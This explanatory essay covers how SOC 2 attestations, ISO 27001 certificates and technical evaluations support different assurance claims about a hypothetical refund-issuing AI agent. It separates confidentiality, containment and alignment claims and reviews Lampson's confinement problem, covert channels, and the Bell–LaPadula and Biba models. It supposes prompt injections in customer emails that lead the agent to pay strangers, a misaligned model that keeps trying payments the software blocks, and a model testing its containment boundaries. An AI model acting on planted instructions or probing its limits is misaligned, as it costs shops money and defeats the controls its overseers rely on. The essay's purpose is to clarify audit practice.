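# How AI safety assurance claims get miscategorized in audits and certifications

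## What an audit claims and how the claim is misread

An audit examines something against requirements published in advance. It is meant to help people who cannot inspect the thing themselves decide how far to trust it. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, and businesses that hand their data to a software supplier rely on audits of the supplier's security. Similar services are now sold for artificial intelligence. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that more than 524 companies work in this market in Britain alone. The department describes AI assurance as ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is.

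Readers can misunderstand an audit even when the measurement and evaluation were sound. An audit supports one kind of claim about one object, but many readers see only a logo on a web page and have to guess what the audit covered. By early 2026 the SOC report, in which an accountant examines a supplier's systems, had become "a badge of trust", in the words of the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

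Suppose a company sells an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools, to online shops. The agent reads and answers customers' emails and issues refunds through the shop's payment system. The company has a clean SOC 2 report, which means an independent accountant examined its measures for protecting customers' data and signed an opinion without reservations. On its website, the company calls the agent "safe" next to a SOC 2 badge. A shop owner deciding whether to buy the agent wants to know how much of that safety claim the accountant's opinion covers.

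### The people in an audit

Accountants call this kind of job an assurance engagement. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of rules that accountants follow internationally, requires at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing being examined; in the example, this is the company selling the agent. The practitioner, here an accounting firm, gathers evidence and signs a conclusion. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report, such as shops that already buy from the company. The practitioner judges against published requirements, called criteria, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes for SOC 2. A SOC 2 client normally pays for its own examination, though in other engagements the users or even a legislature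 may hire the practitioner.

An audit's conclusion depends on the criteria used. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one evaluator might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases over the following three months. The two will get different answers about the same firm. Criteria therefore have to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, since otherwise each reader can take the conclusion to mean something different. The company's website uses the word "safe" without giving any criteria. If the company asked an accountant to sign an opinion that the refund agent is safe, the accountant would have to decline, or else find suitable requirements that define "safe" and sign an opinion on those.

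The shop owner may also not be an intended user. Practitioners often cannot identify everyone who will read a report, and the standard lets them limit the intended users to major stakeholders with common interests. SOC 2 is stricter. According to the Journal of Accountancy, its reports are only for specified parties who know enough about the supplier's system and service to understand them. A visitor to the website sees the badge but not the description of what the accountant examined, which is in the restricted report.

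### From evidence to opinion

The company first makes a statement, for example that its controls over access to customers' email worked as described from January to June. A control is a measure, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave, meant to reduce a stated risk. The accountant works out where the statement would most likely be wrong and chooses procedures to test those parts. These include questioning staff, inspecting records, watching people carry out a routine and repeating it independently. To check that departing staff lost access, the accountant might draw 25 names from the list of leavers and compare each person's last day with the date their login stopped working.

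Under the standard that the Malaysian Institute of Accountants adopted, the accountant must consider the quantity and quality of the evidence, and weigh evidence that contradicts the company's statement as well as evidence that supports it. The company's managers confirm in writing that they have handed over everything relevant they know of. A clean conclusion means that the statement holds "in all material respects", so small errors may remain. If the accountant finds a significant but limited problem, they give a qualified conclusion, which means that the statement holds "except for" that problem. Errors throughout the statement require an adverse conclusion. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the conclusion, declines to give one, or withdraws.

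The result is an opinion on the company's statement, judged against particular criteria. Nothing about the 25 leavers required anyone to run the agent.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants offer two levels of assurance. For one of these, reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states the conclusion positively, for example, that the controls operated effectively. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), a US body affiliated with the AICPA, describes this as "a high but not absolute level of assurance". Assurance can't be absolute because accountants test samples, controls have inherent limits, and most of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

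For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work than for reasonable assurance, typically relying more on questions to staff and comparisons of figures. The conclusion is worded negatively, saying that nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. The practitioner has to warn readers that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Under the international standard, it can fall anywhere from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, and the practitioner ordinarily cannot put a number on it. In the United States, an "examination" gives reasonable assurance and a "review" gives limited assurance, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*.

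Professionals expect readers to misjudge how much assurance a report gives. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, objected to extra requirements in a proposed US rule for reviews of sustainability information because they could lead users to believe that such a review gives more assurance than other reviews do. It advised performing an examination where a review is too weak. The word "audit" can also mislead. The Center for Audit Quality describes contracts that call for an "audit" although the parties may agree that a list of agreed-upon procedures is enough, in which case the accountant reports factual findings and draws no overall conclusion.

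SOC 2 provides the upper level of assurance. In the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (April 2026), Amy Pawlicki, an AICPA vice president, said it gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements. That counts in the company's favor, but the level of assurance describes how sure the accountant is of a statement, not how much the statement covers. Strong assurance that former employees lose their logins gives no assurance that the agent refunds only customers who are owed money.

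### Attestation, certification, evaluation and declaration

Pawlicki also insisted that SOC 2 is an attestation, not a certification. An attestation, as accountants use the term, is an independent accountant's opinion on a stated subject. The report containing the opinion also describes the controls, and its coverage varies by client. A SOC 2 examination can address any combination of five areas: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Pawlicki therefore objects to a uniform badge, which would imply that every company holding one had done the same things.

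In a certification, an independent body states that something meets a standard. Products, processes, systems and people can all be certified, according to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from IAF, the forum of accreditation bodies that closed in January 2026. The same page lists ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, among the standards for management systems. A management system is the policies, roles and routines an organization uses to handle a class of risk. An ISO 27001 certificate held by the refund company would thus concern how the company runs its security, and a reader who thought it certified the agent would be mistaken.

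Certifiers and accountants use "attestation" differently. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines terms for certifiers, applies the word to any statement that someone has demonstrated that specified requirements are met. Under this definition, certification is one type of attestation, so Pawlicki's contrast between the two does not hold. The accountants' narrower sense applies to SOC 2.

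A company can also vouch for itself, which ISO/IEC calls a declaration. It is still a declaration when an outside consultant does the checking under the company's control. The website's claim that the agent is "safe" is arguably not a declaration, because it doesn't refer to a stated requirement that the agent could meet or fail.

In a technical evaluation, someone operates the system and records what it does. An evaluator might send the refund agent 500 emails, some containing a hidden instruction to pay the sender, and count the wrongful payments. The count is a measurement, and someone must still judge whether, say, three wrongful payments in 500 emails is acceptable.

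Evidence about a company's routines cannot replace a measurement like this, though people may be tempted to treat it as if it could. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, draw on an existing distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance, and technology-oriented audits, which examine the properties of the AI system. Their assessment method covers both because each is incomplete alone. They take it as a widely accepted premise that governance shapes how a system later behaves. They do not try to show that good process causes good outcomes, and they add that a rigorous test would need long studies across many fields. The premise is plausible and might give the shop owner some reason to prefer a well-run supplier, but an accountant who signs an opinion on controls has not tested it.

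### Miscategorization and other failures

Miscategorization means treating evidence for one kind of claim as evidence for another kind, or evidence about one object as evidence about another. The shop owner would make the first mistake by reading an opinion on data protection as evidence that the agent pays out refunds correctly, and the second by reading an opinion on the company's email storage as an opinion on the AI model, which another developer may have trained. Neither mistake requires anyone to lie. The badge can be genuine and the company can sincerely believe that its agent is safe; the shop owner only has to assume that the badge is the basis for that belief.

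An audit report can also be false, which is a different problem from misreading and needs a different remedy. In the podcast, Pawlicki described allegations that some software vendors promise clean opinions and draft boilerplate reports, which an accountant then signs without doing any work. In 2026 anonymous posts accused one vendor, Delve, of achieving its speed by skipping major requirements. The Tech (2026), an MIT newspaper, reported that the founders denied this and called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". A fabricated report doesn't support even the narrow claim it was meant to support.

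An accountant can also do genuine work badly. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes firms that use identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for every SOC 2 client. Accountants who review other firms' work class such jobs as "nonconforming". A single file may look normal, so when reviewers see signs of elevated risk, they may compare several, often about five.

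A true claim can also go out of date. An accountant has no duty to perform further procedures after the date of the report. If the refund company moves its customers' email to a new host a week later, the opinion still accurately describes an arrangement that no longer exists. Pawlicki advises a new SOC 2 examination every year. Certifiers repeat their checks to keep a certificate valid, which ISO/IEC calls surveillance, and they can suspend or withdraw a certificate if its holder no longer meets the requirements.

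None of these remedies addresses miscategorization. A report on access to customers' email can be honest, careful and recent and still provide no evidence about which refunds the agent will issue.

Accountants have some defenses against this misreading. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' standard, a practitioner using criteria designed for a specific purpose must warn readers that the results may not suit another purpose. A practitioner who examines only one aspect of a subject may need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole, and one who examines several aspects may give a separate conclusion on each. These rules are sensible, but they affect only the text of the report, so they don't help the shop owner, who has seen only the badge.

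### What "safe" could mean

The company could mean at least three things by "safe." A confidentiality claim is that specified information does not reach unauthorized parties. A containment claim is that an agent cannot cause effects outside a specified boundary, whatever it tries. An alignment claim is that a model tends to act as intended, even when nothing would stop it from doing otherwise.

Which of these, if any, can the shop owner reasonably infer from a clean SOC 2 report? Would the inference be about the company, the software around the model, or the model itself?

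## How SOC 2 and ISO 27001 connect controls to risks

The shop owner can learn more by asking the refund company for the SOC 2 report behind the badge, and for its ISO 27001 certificate if it has one. For both, a company works out what could go wrong, puts controls in place, and has an outsider check them. The company also mostly decides which risks count.

### From SAS 70 to SOC reports

SOC 2 replaced SAS 70 reports, which buyers had been misreading for years. SAS 70, a US auditing standard that took effect in the early 1990s, dealt with a narrow problem in financial audits. The Journal of Accountancy's *Replacing SAS 70* (2010) gives the example of a health insurer that pays another firm to process its claims. That firm's figures end up in the insurer's accounts, so the insurer's auditor needs evidence that they are right. Under SAS 70, one accountant could examine the claims processor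 and write a report for the auditors of all its customers, so those auditors did not each have to visit.

Software and data-center companies also used SAS 70 reports to reassure prospective customers who worried about security. According to *Understanding the New SOC Reports* (2011), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, many large companies posted theirs online as a seal of approval. The magazine CFO reported in 2010 that the software company NetSuite had told website visitors that its SAS 70 "certification" meant their data was "always backed up and safely stored". NetSuite changed the wording when the magazine asked about it. SAS 70 certification did not exist, and the standard did not apply to privacy or security controls that had no bearing on customers' financial reporting. Accountants were partly to blame because, as the Journal of Accountancy acknowledged, many had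 used SAS 70 to report on such controls anyway.

Another weakness of SAS 70 was that the supplier's managers chose which controls the accountant would test. ISACA notes that the accountant was not allowed to choose others. The research firm Gartner criticized reliance on these reports in a press release that InsuranceNewsNet ran as *Gartner Says SAS 70 Is Not Proof of Security, Continuity or Privacy* (2010). Gartner said a report proved only that an auditing firm agreed that the supplier was performing the controls it had paid the firm to evaluate. It also said that the fuller kind of SAS 70 report gave very high assurance about those controls. Accounting Today's *Gartner Report on SAS 70 Audits Creates Confusion* defended the auditors on similar grounds, attributing the false sense of security to misuse and ignorance of the reports. The evidence was often good, but buyers used it to draw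 conclusions it did not support.

The AICPA responded by offering three reports, described in Accounting Today's *AICPA Offers Guidance on Next Generation of SAS 70*. SOC 1 kept the old subject, controls relevant to customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 covers security and four related areas. SOC 3 covers the same areas as SOC 2, but anyone may read the report and a company may post it with a seal. This is an improvement for buyers who care about security, because they can now get a report on it. However, *CFO* magazine predicted that nothing would stop suppliers from exaggerating what the new reports meant. Pawlicki told the Journal of Accountancy that by 2026 some vendors were selling what they called "SOC certification".

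### What a SOC 2 report contains

Accountants judge a SOC 2 client against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The five categories in the title have specific meanings:

- **Security:** the company protects information and systems against unauthorized access, unauthorized disclosure and damage.
- **Availability:** customers can get at the system and its information as promised. The category sets no minimum performance of its own.
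- **Processing integrity:** the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized.
- **Confidentiality:** the company protects information designated as confidential, from the time it receives or creates it until it disposes of it.
- **Privacy:** the company collects, uses, keeps, discloses and disposes of personal information as promised.

Thirty-three "common criteria" apply to every category. They cover areas such as how managers assess risks, who gets access to data, how the company watches for trouble, and how it handles suppliers. Security has only these criteria, and each of the other categories adds more. In principle an accountant can report on any category alone, but the common criteria would still apply, and arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference page on software quality, lists security as always required. The company decides whether to add the others. The audit firm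 Crowe, in *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report*, points out that each one costs more and advises clients to look for a matching benefit, such as new business. A company may therefore leave out a category simply to save money.

The SOC 2 criteria are general. CC6.2, for example, requires a company to remove a user's credentials when it no longer authorizes that user's access, but the AICPA doesn't set a deadline or prescribe a tool. Many criteria end with the words "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the company's commitments to its customers, which can appear in contracts, service agreements or public statements, and from the system requirements that follow from those commitments. If the refund company has promised shops that it closes a departing employee's account within an hour, the accountant has to judge its controls against that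 promise. A competitor that has promised only "appropriate" access faces an easier test under the same criterion.

One example of a finished report is the one for QuesTek (2026), which sells a digital platform called ICMD. It opens with the accountant's opinion, followed by management's assertion and a description of the system. About eighty pages of criteria, controls and tests come next, and then management's replies to the problems the accountant found.

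The description tells readers what the accountant examined. The AICPA has nine criteria for it, and Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) highlights two that were then new, which require the company to disclose its principal commitments to customers and certain incidents. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) lists three claims that managers make in the assertion for a Type 2 report, the fuller kind: that the description matches the system the company actually ran, that the controls were suitably designed to meet the commitments, and that the controls worked throughout the period. The accountant gives an opinion on each claim.

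A Type 1 report leaves out the last of these. It covers the design of controls on a single date, whereas a Type 2 report covers a period, which arc42 puts at three months or more, typically six to twelve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a Type 1 report, *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025), which covers one platform, one category (security) and one date, August 1, 2025. A report like this on the refund company could show that it had a sensible procedure for closing accounts on that day, but not that anyone had followed the procedure in July.

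A Type 2 report lists each test and its result. When a control did not work as described, the accountant records an exception, but the overall opinion can still be clean if the exceptions are not serious enough. Managers often reply in the report that they have fixed the problem. In the report of CDCK (2026), the company behind the forum software Discourse, the accountant states that the examination did not cover these replies, so a reader has only the company's word that the problem was fixed.

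An examination can also leave subcontractors' controls untested. A company can include those controls or carve them out. If it carves them out, the accountant assumes that certain controls exist at the subcontractor and does not test them. CDCK carved out its subcontractors, and the refund company could do the same with its cloud host, its payment processor and the developer of its AI model. It would still have to meet the criterion on assessing suppliers' risks, but the accountant would check how the company reviewed the model's developer and would not need to examine the model.

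The customer is responsible for other controls. For example, CC6.2 covers only users whose access the company administers. If the shop owner creates logins for the shop's staff, the shop owner has to close them, and an auditor who gives the refund company a clean report assumes that the shop owner does so.

SOC 2 is not a certification, as Pawlicki says, and engagements differ. Someone who hears "certified" expects a yes-or-no answer to a question that is the same for everyone. The Journal of Accountancy notes that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance". A reader has to check the opinion, the exceptions and the exclusions, and then what the company chose to have examined. Prog Leasing's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) covers all five categories for the year to June 2025. ContractPodAi (2025), which sells AI-based contract management software, has a Type 2 report on security, availability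 and confidentiality. Both companies can truthfully say they have a SOC 2 Type 2 report, but only Prog Leasing's contains an opinion on whether controls kept the processing accurate.

### How ISO 27001 works

SOC 2 starts from a company's promises to customers, while ISO 27001 starts from the company's own assessment of its risks. The text of the standard, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), consists mostly of requirements for a management system. A company that claims to conform must meet all of them, but it has far more freedom over individual controls.

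The company begins by setting the scope. It must consider where its work depends on other organizations and put the result in writing. The Dutch software company Visma Verzuim published its *Statement of Applicability ISO 27001:2022* (2023), which includes a scope statement. The scope covers customer information in the development, hosting, maintenance, consultancy, sales and support of its online software, along with its own corporate information. The refund company could write an equally wide scope or limit it to the servers that hold customers' email.

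Next, the company assesses its risks. It decides how much risk it will accept, then looks for ways information within the scope could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. It assigns each risk an owner, estimates how bad the consequences would be and how likely they are, and compares the resulting level of risk with the level it has said it will accept. ISO 27001 prescribes no scale or threshold. It requires only that repeated assessments give consistent, valid and comparable results.

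The company then decides how to treat each risk. It might reduce the risk with controls, avoid it by dropping the activity, share it through insurance, or accept it. Controls can come from any source, including the company's own staff. After choosing them, the company compares them with Annex A, a reference list at the back of the standard, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. Annex A has 93 controls in the 2022 edition, down from 114 in 2013, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*. A company may exclude any of the 93 if it can justify doing so, though people sometimes mistake Annex A for a list of compulsory measures.

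The Statement of Applicability lists the necessary controls, the reason for each, whether the company has implemented it, and the reason for excluding any Annex A control. According to guidance from DEWR, Australia's employment department, a company should select a control because it helps bring the likelihood or impact of a risk down to an acceptable level. Readers of the statement can see which controls the company thinks it needs, but usually not the risk assessment behind those decisions. The risk owners approve the treatment plan and accept whatever risk remains, so a company can knowingly keep a risk and still conform to the standard.

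The company must audit itself at planned intervals, and its top managers must review the results. To be certified, it must also be audited by an outside certification body, normally in two stages. The auditors first read the documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, and judge whether the company is ready for the second stage. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether the management system operates as documented. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit of parts of the system at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. If the auditors find that the company doesn't meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity. The company must correct it, find the cause and check for similar failures elsewhere.

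### A departed employee who keeps access

Suppose a support worker leaves the refund company on a Friday and can still read the email of every shop's customers on Monday.

Under SOC 2, the company starts from its contracts, which promise that only authorized staff can read customers' email. A login that still works after someone leaves threatens that promise, so the company should identify it in the risk assessment that the common criteria require. To meet CC6.2, which applies directly, the company adopts a control under which the personnel office reports each departure on the person's last day and the IT team closes the accounts within 24 hours. Managers also review the list of people with access every quarter.

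The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion as guidance on what to consider. It revised these in 2022 without changing the criteria themselves (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* notes that the revised points now address cutting off remote employees' access immediately when they leave. A company may adapt a point of focus to its circumstances, and nobody has to assess whether it has addressed each one.

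The accountant now draws the sample of 25 leavers. Suppose the IT team closed 23 accounts on time and left two open for nine days. The accountant records the two exceptions, then judges how much they matter based on whether anyone used the logins, whether the quarterly review would have caught them, and whether the problem extends beyond two people. Depending on the answers, the opinion stays clean or becomes qualified, but the full report lists both exceptions either way.

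The test covers only people on the list of leavers. If the personnel office doesn't record contractors, no sample will include one, so a careful accountant also checks that the list is complete. Some accountants might just ask the IT manager whether accounts close on time and accept the answer without testing it. The Journal of Accountancy warns that rushed examinations may rely too heavily on such questioning.

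Under ISO 27001, the company enters the same event in its risk assessment as a possible loss of confidentiality and makes the head of support its owner. Suppose it rates the consequences 4 out of 5 and the likelihood 3 out of 5, multiplies them to get 12, and has decided to accept no score above 8, so it has to treat the risk. Annex A has controls on removing access rights (5.18), returning laptops and other assets (5.11), and duties that continue after someone leaves (6.5). The company marks all three as necessary and implemented in its Statement of Applicability.

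The certification auditors might pull the same 25 names and find the same two open accounts. They would record a nonconformity, and the company might discover that nobody reports Friday afternoon departures. Once the company has dealt with this, the certification body certifies that its management system meets the standard for the stated scope. A shop owner who sees the certificate can't tell from it what the auditors found about the 25 leavers, or whether they checked leavers at all.

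Both regimes handle this risk well because it is familiar, it is clearly a security risk, and every step has a dated record. An auditor can check those records without trusting anyone's judgment about what counts as a failure.

### An agent that refunds the wrong people

Now suppose every departed employee has lost access. The agent logs in to the payment system with credentials the company gave it. It reads an email from someone who never bought anything and sends that person $80. The payment log would show an authorized account making an authorized type of payment.

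In SOC 2, this risk fits most naturally under processing integrity, which the AICPA describes as addressing whether systems achieve the purpose for which they exist, free from error and manipulation. If the company includes the category and has promised to refund only customers who qualify under the shop's policy, the accountant can assess the company's controls against that specific promise. The company might match each refund to an order, block payments to any card other than the one used for the purchase, and have an employee review a sample every day. The accountant could inspect the records of these checks and repeat them for 40 refunds.

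A clean result would be good evidence that the company's controls keep refunds within the shop's policy, which is most of what the shop owner wants to know. It would be much weaker evidence that the agent makes good decisions, because the card check would stop a payment to a stranger's card even if the agent had badly misjudged the email.

The company can also leave the category out. Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* (2026) for Agentforce Operations, an AI agent product, covers security, availability and confidentiality, the same three as ContractPodAi's. This isn't improper and doesn't suggest that either product makes mistakes, but a buyer who cares about accuracy needs other evidence.

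Including the category may not be enough either, because the company writes the specification. The company could promise only that the system will process every refund request within five minutes and keep a full record. An agent that sends an $80 refund to the wrong person in four minutes and records it would meet that specification.

A security-only report could pick up the risk to some extent. The AICPA's explanation of security mentions incorrect processing and misuse of software. The common criteria require managers to consider fraud and to take account of least privilege (giving each user no more access than the job needs), which might lead them to cap the agent's refunds at $50. One point of focus recommends monitoring for "unauthorized actions of authorized personnel", which a company could reasonably extend to an agent. But because this is only a point of focus, a company that monitors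 its staff and ignores its agent does not automatically fail the criterion.

Under ISO 27001, people could also disagree about whether a wrong refund is an information security risk at all. The standard concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. After the mistaken payment, the ledger correctly shows who received the $80 and when. The shop has lost money, but the information is arguably intact. A company could in good faith treat wrong refunds as an ordinary business risk and leave them out of its ISO 27001 risk assessment.

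The company could just as well argue that the risk belongs in the assessment, especially if the email contained a prompt injection, which is text planted for the agent to follow as an instruction. A prompt injection looks like an attack on an information system, and a false entry about who is owed a refund looks like a loss of integrity. The company could then apply Annex A's control on separating conflicting duties (5.3), so that the agent proposes refunds and an employee approves them, or design its own control.

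Even then, the risk can go untreated for several reasons. The scope might cover only the email servers, or the company might rate wrong refunds as unlikely. The risk owner might also accept them, perhaps because they cost about $200 a month and reviewing every refund would cost $3,000. That could be sensible for the company, but the risk owner works for the company, and the shops lose the $200. The standard requires the company to identify what interested parties such as customers need, but lets it decide which of those needs its management system will address.

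### Who decides, and what an auditor can challenge

| Decision | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | What the auditor can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The company describes the system and may carve out subcontractors | The company sets the scope | A description that misrepresents the system; a scope that ignores important dependencies |
| Risks | The company chooses the categories, makes the commitments and assesses what threatens them | The company sets its own acceptance level and rates each risk | A missing or careless assessment; results that are inconsistent |
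| Controls | The company designs them to meet the criteria | The company selects them and justifies any exclusion from Annex A | A control too weak for its purpose; an exclusion without a good reason |
| Tests | The accountant chooses them | The certification auditors choose them | Evidence that is thin or contradicts the company |

SOC 2 gives the company less freedom than SAS 70 did. Once the company picks a category, it normally has to address every criterion in that category, and an accountant who finds no adequate control for one can say so in the opinion. According to the contents listed by the bookseller World of Books, the AICPA's SOC 2 guide also has the accountant consider whether the company's stated commitments are appropriate. An accountant could reasonably object to the refund company's five-minute promise if its contracts also promise correct refunds.

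ISO 27001 auditors also have room to question a company's risk assessment. zeusem's *ISO27001 2022 Certification Notes*, a set of course notes, says trainees should learn to assess how effective a company's risk assessment method is. The notes are weak evidence of what auditors do in practice, but they fit the standard, which has requirements for the method as well as the paperwork. An auditor could ask why a company whose main product pays out money has no entry for wrong payments in its risk assessment.

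Auditors use these powers within limits that the company sets. Zeltser argues in *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox* that SOC 2 standardized security reporting but left suppliers to set the system boundary and pick their own auditor. An accountant can turn down an engagement whose boundary would mislead readers, but cannot make a client pay for an opinion on processing integrity. Likewise, a certification auditor can question how a company rated a risk but cannot decide how much risk the company should accept.

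## Confidentiality, containment and alignment as separate claims

A company that calls its AI agent "safe" could be making a claim about who gets information (confidentiality), the worst the agent could do (containment), or what the model tends to do (alignment). To make any of these claims precise, the company has to say what is being protected, against whom or what, under which conditions, and what observation would prove the claim wrong.

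### The three claims defined

For the refund agent, the answers might look like this:

| | Confidentiality claim | Containment claim | Alignment claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Customers' emails reach only the customer, the shop and five support workers | The agent cannot refund more than $50 per order or pay any card except the one used for the purchase | The model refunds customers who qualify under the shop's policy and refuses the rest |
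| What it protects | The emails | The shop's money beyond those limits | The shop's interest in correct refunds |
| Against whom or what | Anyone not on the list, inside or outside the company | The agent, whatever it tries | The model's own choices |
| Conditions | On the company's servers, in transit and in the agent's replies | The payment software enforces the limits, and the agent has no other way to pay | Ordinary and hostile emails, with nothing to block a wrong refund |
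| Refuting observation | One email in the hands of someone not on the list | One payment outside the limits | More wrong refunds than the stated rate, say 1 in 1,000 |

A containment claim covers everything the agent could do, including things it has never tried. A year without a payment over the limit is weak support, because the agent may never have attempted one. To test the claim, someone has to try hard to push such a payment through. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, takes the same view of its own test environments. Its *Incident Report* on a test that went wrong in July 2026 states that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

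An alignment claim describes a tendency, so it needs to state a rate. Neither one wrong refund nor a short run of correct ones can show whether the claim is true. A model that errs on average once in 1,000 emails would handle 500 emails without an error about 61% of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 emails in a row with no mistakes, and those emails have to resemble the ones the agent will handle in deployment.

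The last condition in the alignment column matters because a clean payment log could be due entirely to checks in the payment software. The evaluator therefore has to look at what the model tried to do. AISI (2026) defines alignment similarly, as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have given it.

### Why none of the claims implies another

Confidentiality implies neither containment nor alignment. Even if nobody outside the list ever sees a customer's email, the agent could still send $80,000 to a stranger, because keeping the emails secret doesn't limit payments. The model could also be misaligned and approve any request that mentions a lawyer.

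Even if the payment limits hold, the agent can paste one customer's home address into a reply to another, so containment doesn't imply confidentiality. It doesn't imply alignment either, because the model might repeatedly try to pay strangers while the payment software rejects every attempt.

A well-aligned model does not guarantee confidentiality or containment. An intruder could copy the emails from a backup that the model never touches. A model that has handled every refund correctly might also have unlimited access to the shop's bank account, with nothing to stop a large payment if it makes a mistake.

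A company could define containment so broadly that it includes some confidentiality. If an AI agent handles emails for several shops in a system that no information can leave, outsiders can't get the emails. But the agent might still show one shop's emails to another shop's staff, who use the same system. A company that wants credit for both containment and confidentiality should state both claims.

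The claims can still be weak evidence for one another. A well-aligned model probably leaks less, and a company that is careful with encryption may also be careful with payments. This helps a buyer with no better evidence, but testing the claim the buyer cares about gives much stronger evidence.

People have made this kind of mistake for years with the padlock in web browsers. The padlock meant that the browser had an encrypted connection to the site named in the address bar, which protected the traffic against anyone trying to read or alter it. Many people took the padlock to mean that the site was honest.

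When Google announced in May 2023 that its Chrome browser would retire the padlock icon, it reported that only 14% of the million most popular sites had supported encrypted connections in 2013. By 2023, more than 95% of the pages people loaded in Chrome on Windows used them. Google also reported that only 11% of participants in its 2021 study correctly understood the padlock's precise meaning, and that nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, used encryption and so displayed the padlock.

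The 11% figure measures exact understanding, so the other 89% did not necessarily all think the padlock meant a site was honest. The phishing figure is more damaging, because if nearly all honest sites and nearly all phishing sites show the same sign, it cannot help anyone tell them apart. The padlock may have helped a little when encryption was rare and took some effort to get, but that changed as encryption became normal. Although the encryption had worked throughout, Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon in September 2023. It still marked unencrypted pages as not secure.

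### Secrecy and integrity in older computer security

Computer scientists worked on these distinctions, in different terms, long before AI agents existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's service program and has to give it private data, such as income figures for a tax calculation. By confining the program, Lampson meant stopping it from passing information to anyone except the customer who called it. "Confinement" was originally about confidentiality, while the containment claim covers any effect outside a boundary.

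Lampson assumed that the customer had already prevented all unauthorized access. That left two dangers, that the service might not perform as advertised and that it might leak the data. A customer can use wrong answers as evidence in a complaint but will generally see no sign of a leak. Lampson set the first danger aside because it seemed to have no general technical solution short of certifying the program. A wrong refund is an example of the first danger, so a perfect solution to the confinement problem would not prevent it.

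Lampson lists several ways a program can leak data. It can remember the data until the program's owner calls it, write the data to a file, or vary its load on the computer in a pattern that another program can detect. It can also encode data in its bill. If the program may charge any amount from $0.01 to $10.24, there are 1,024 possible bills, so each bill can carry 10 bits of information to the owner. Lampson calls the bill a legitimate channel because the owner has to receive it. Channels that nobody intended for communication, such as the load on the computer, are covert channels.

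One solution is total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. A less drastic rule is that any program it calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer must determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, for instance by computing the bill from published prices. Lampson also observed that confinement is a constraint placed on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. Containment is similar. A tester can learn a lot about a boundary without knowing anything about the model inside it, so a buyer can learn little about the model from the test results.

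At about the same time David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, at the US research organization MITRE, were writing rules for computers that hold documents at several levels of secrecy. Give each user and each document a number, with higher numbers for more secret levels. Under the Bell–LaPadula rules:

- a user at level *u* may read a document at level *d* only if *u* ≥ *d*;
- a user at level *u* may write to a document at level *d* only if *u* ≤ *d*.

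Together, the two rules keep secrets from passing to a lower level. The first stops a clerk at level 1 from reading a war plan at level 2. The second stops a general at level 2 from copying the plan into a level 1 document, where the clerk could read it.

The second rule also allows the clerk to write to the war plan, because 1 ≤ 2. The clerk can overwrite the whole plan without being able to read it. This would ruin the plan without breaking either rule or revealing a secret to anyone at a lower level. Designers of real systems often added a stricter rule against such blind writing, but secrecy alone doesn't require one.

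Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this gap in the mid-1970s by assigning levels of integrity, meaning how far people can trust something to be correct and unaltered. Biba reversed both rules, so a user may write to a document only if the user's integrity level is at least as high as the document's, and may read it only if the document's level is at least as high as the user's. The low-integrity clerk can no longer overwrite the high-integrity plan, but Biba's rules alone would let the clerk read it. A system can therefore satisfy either set of rules and still fail to protect what the other set protects.

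Biba's restriction on reading protects the reader from bad documents. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper on computers with several secrecy levels, describes the same danger from Trojan horses, programs that contain hidden malicious code. A Trojan horse introduced at a low level can usually run at higher levels too, with the access of whoever runs it.

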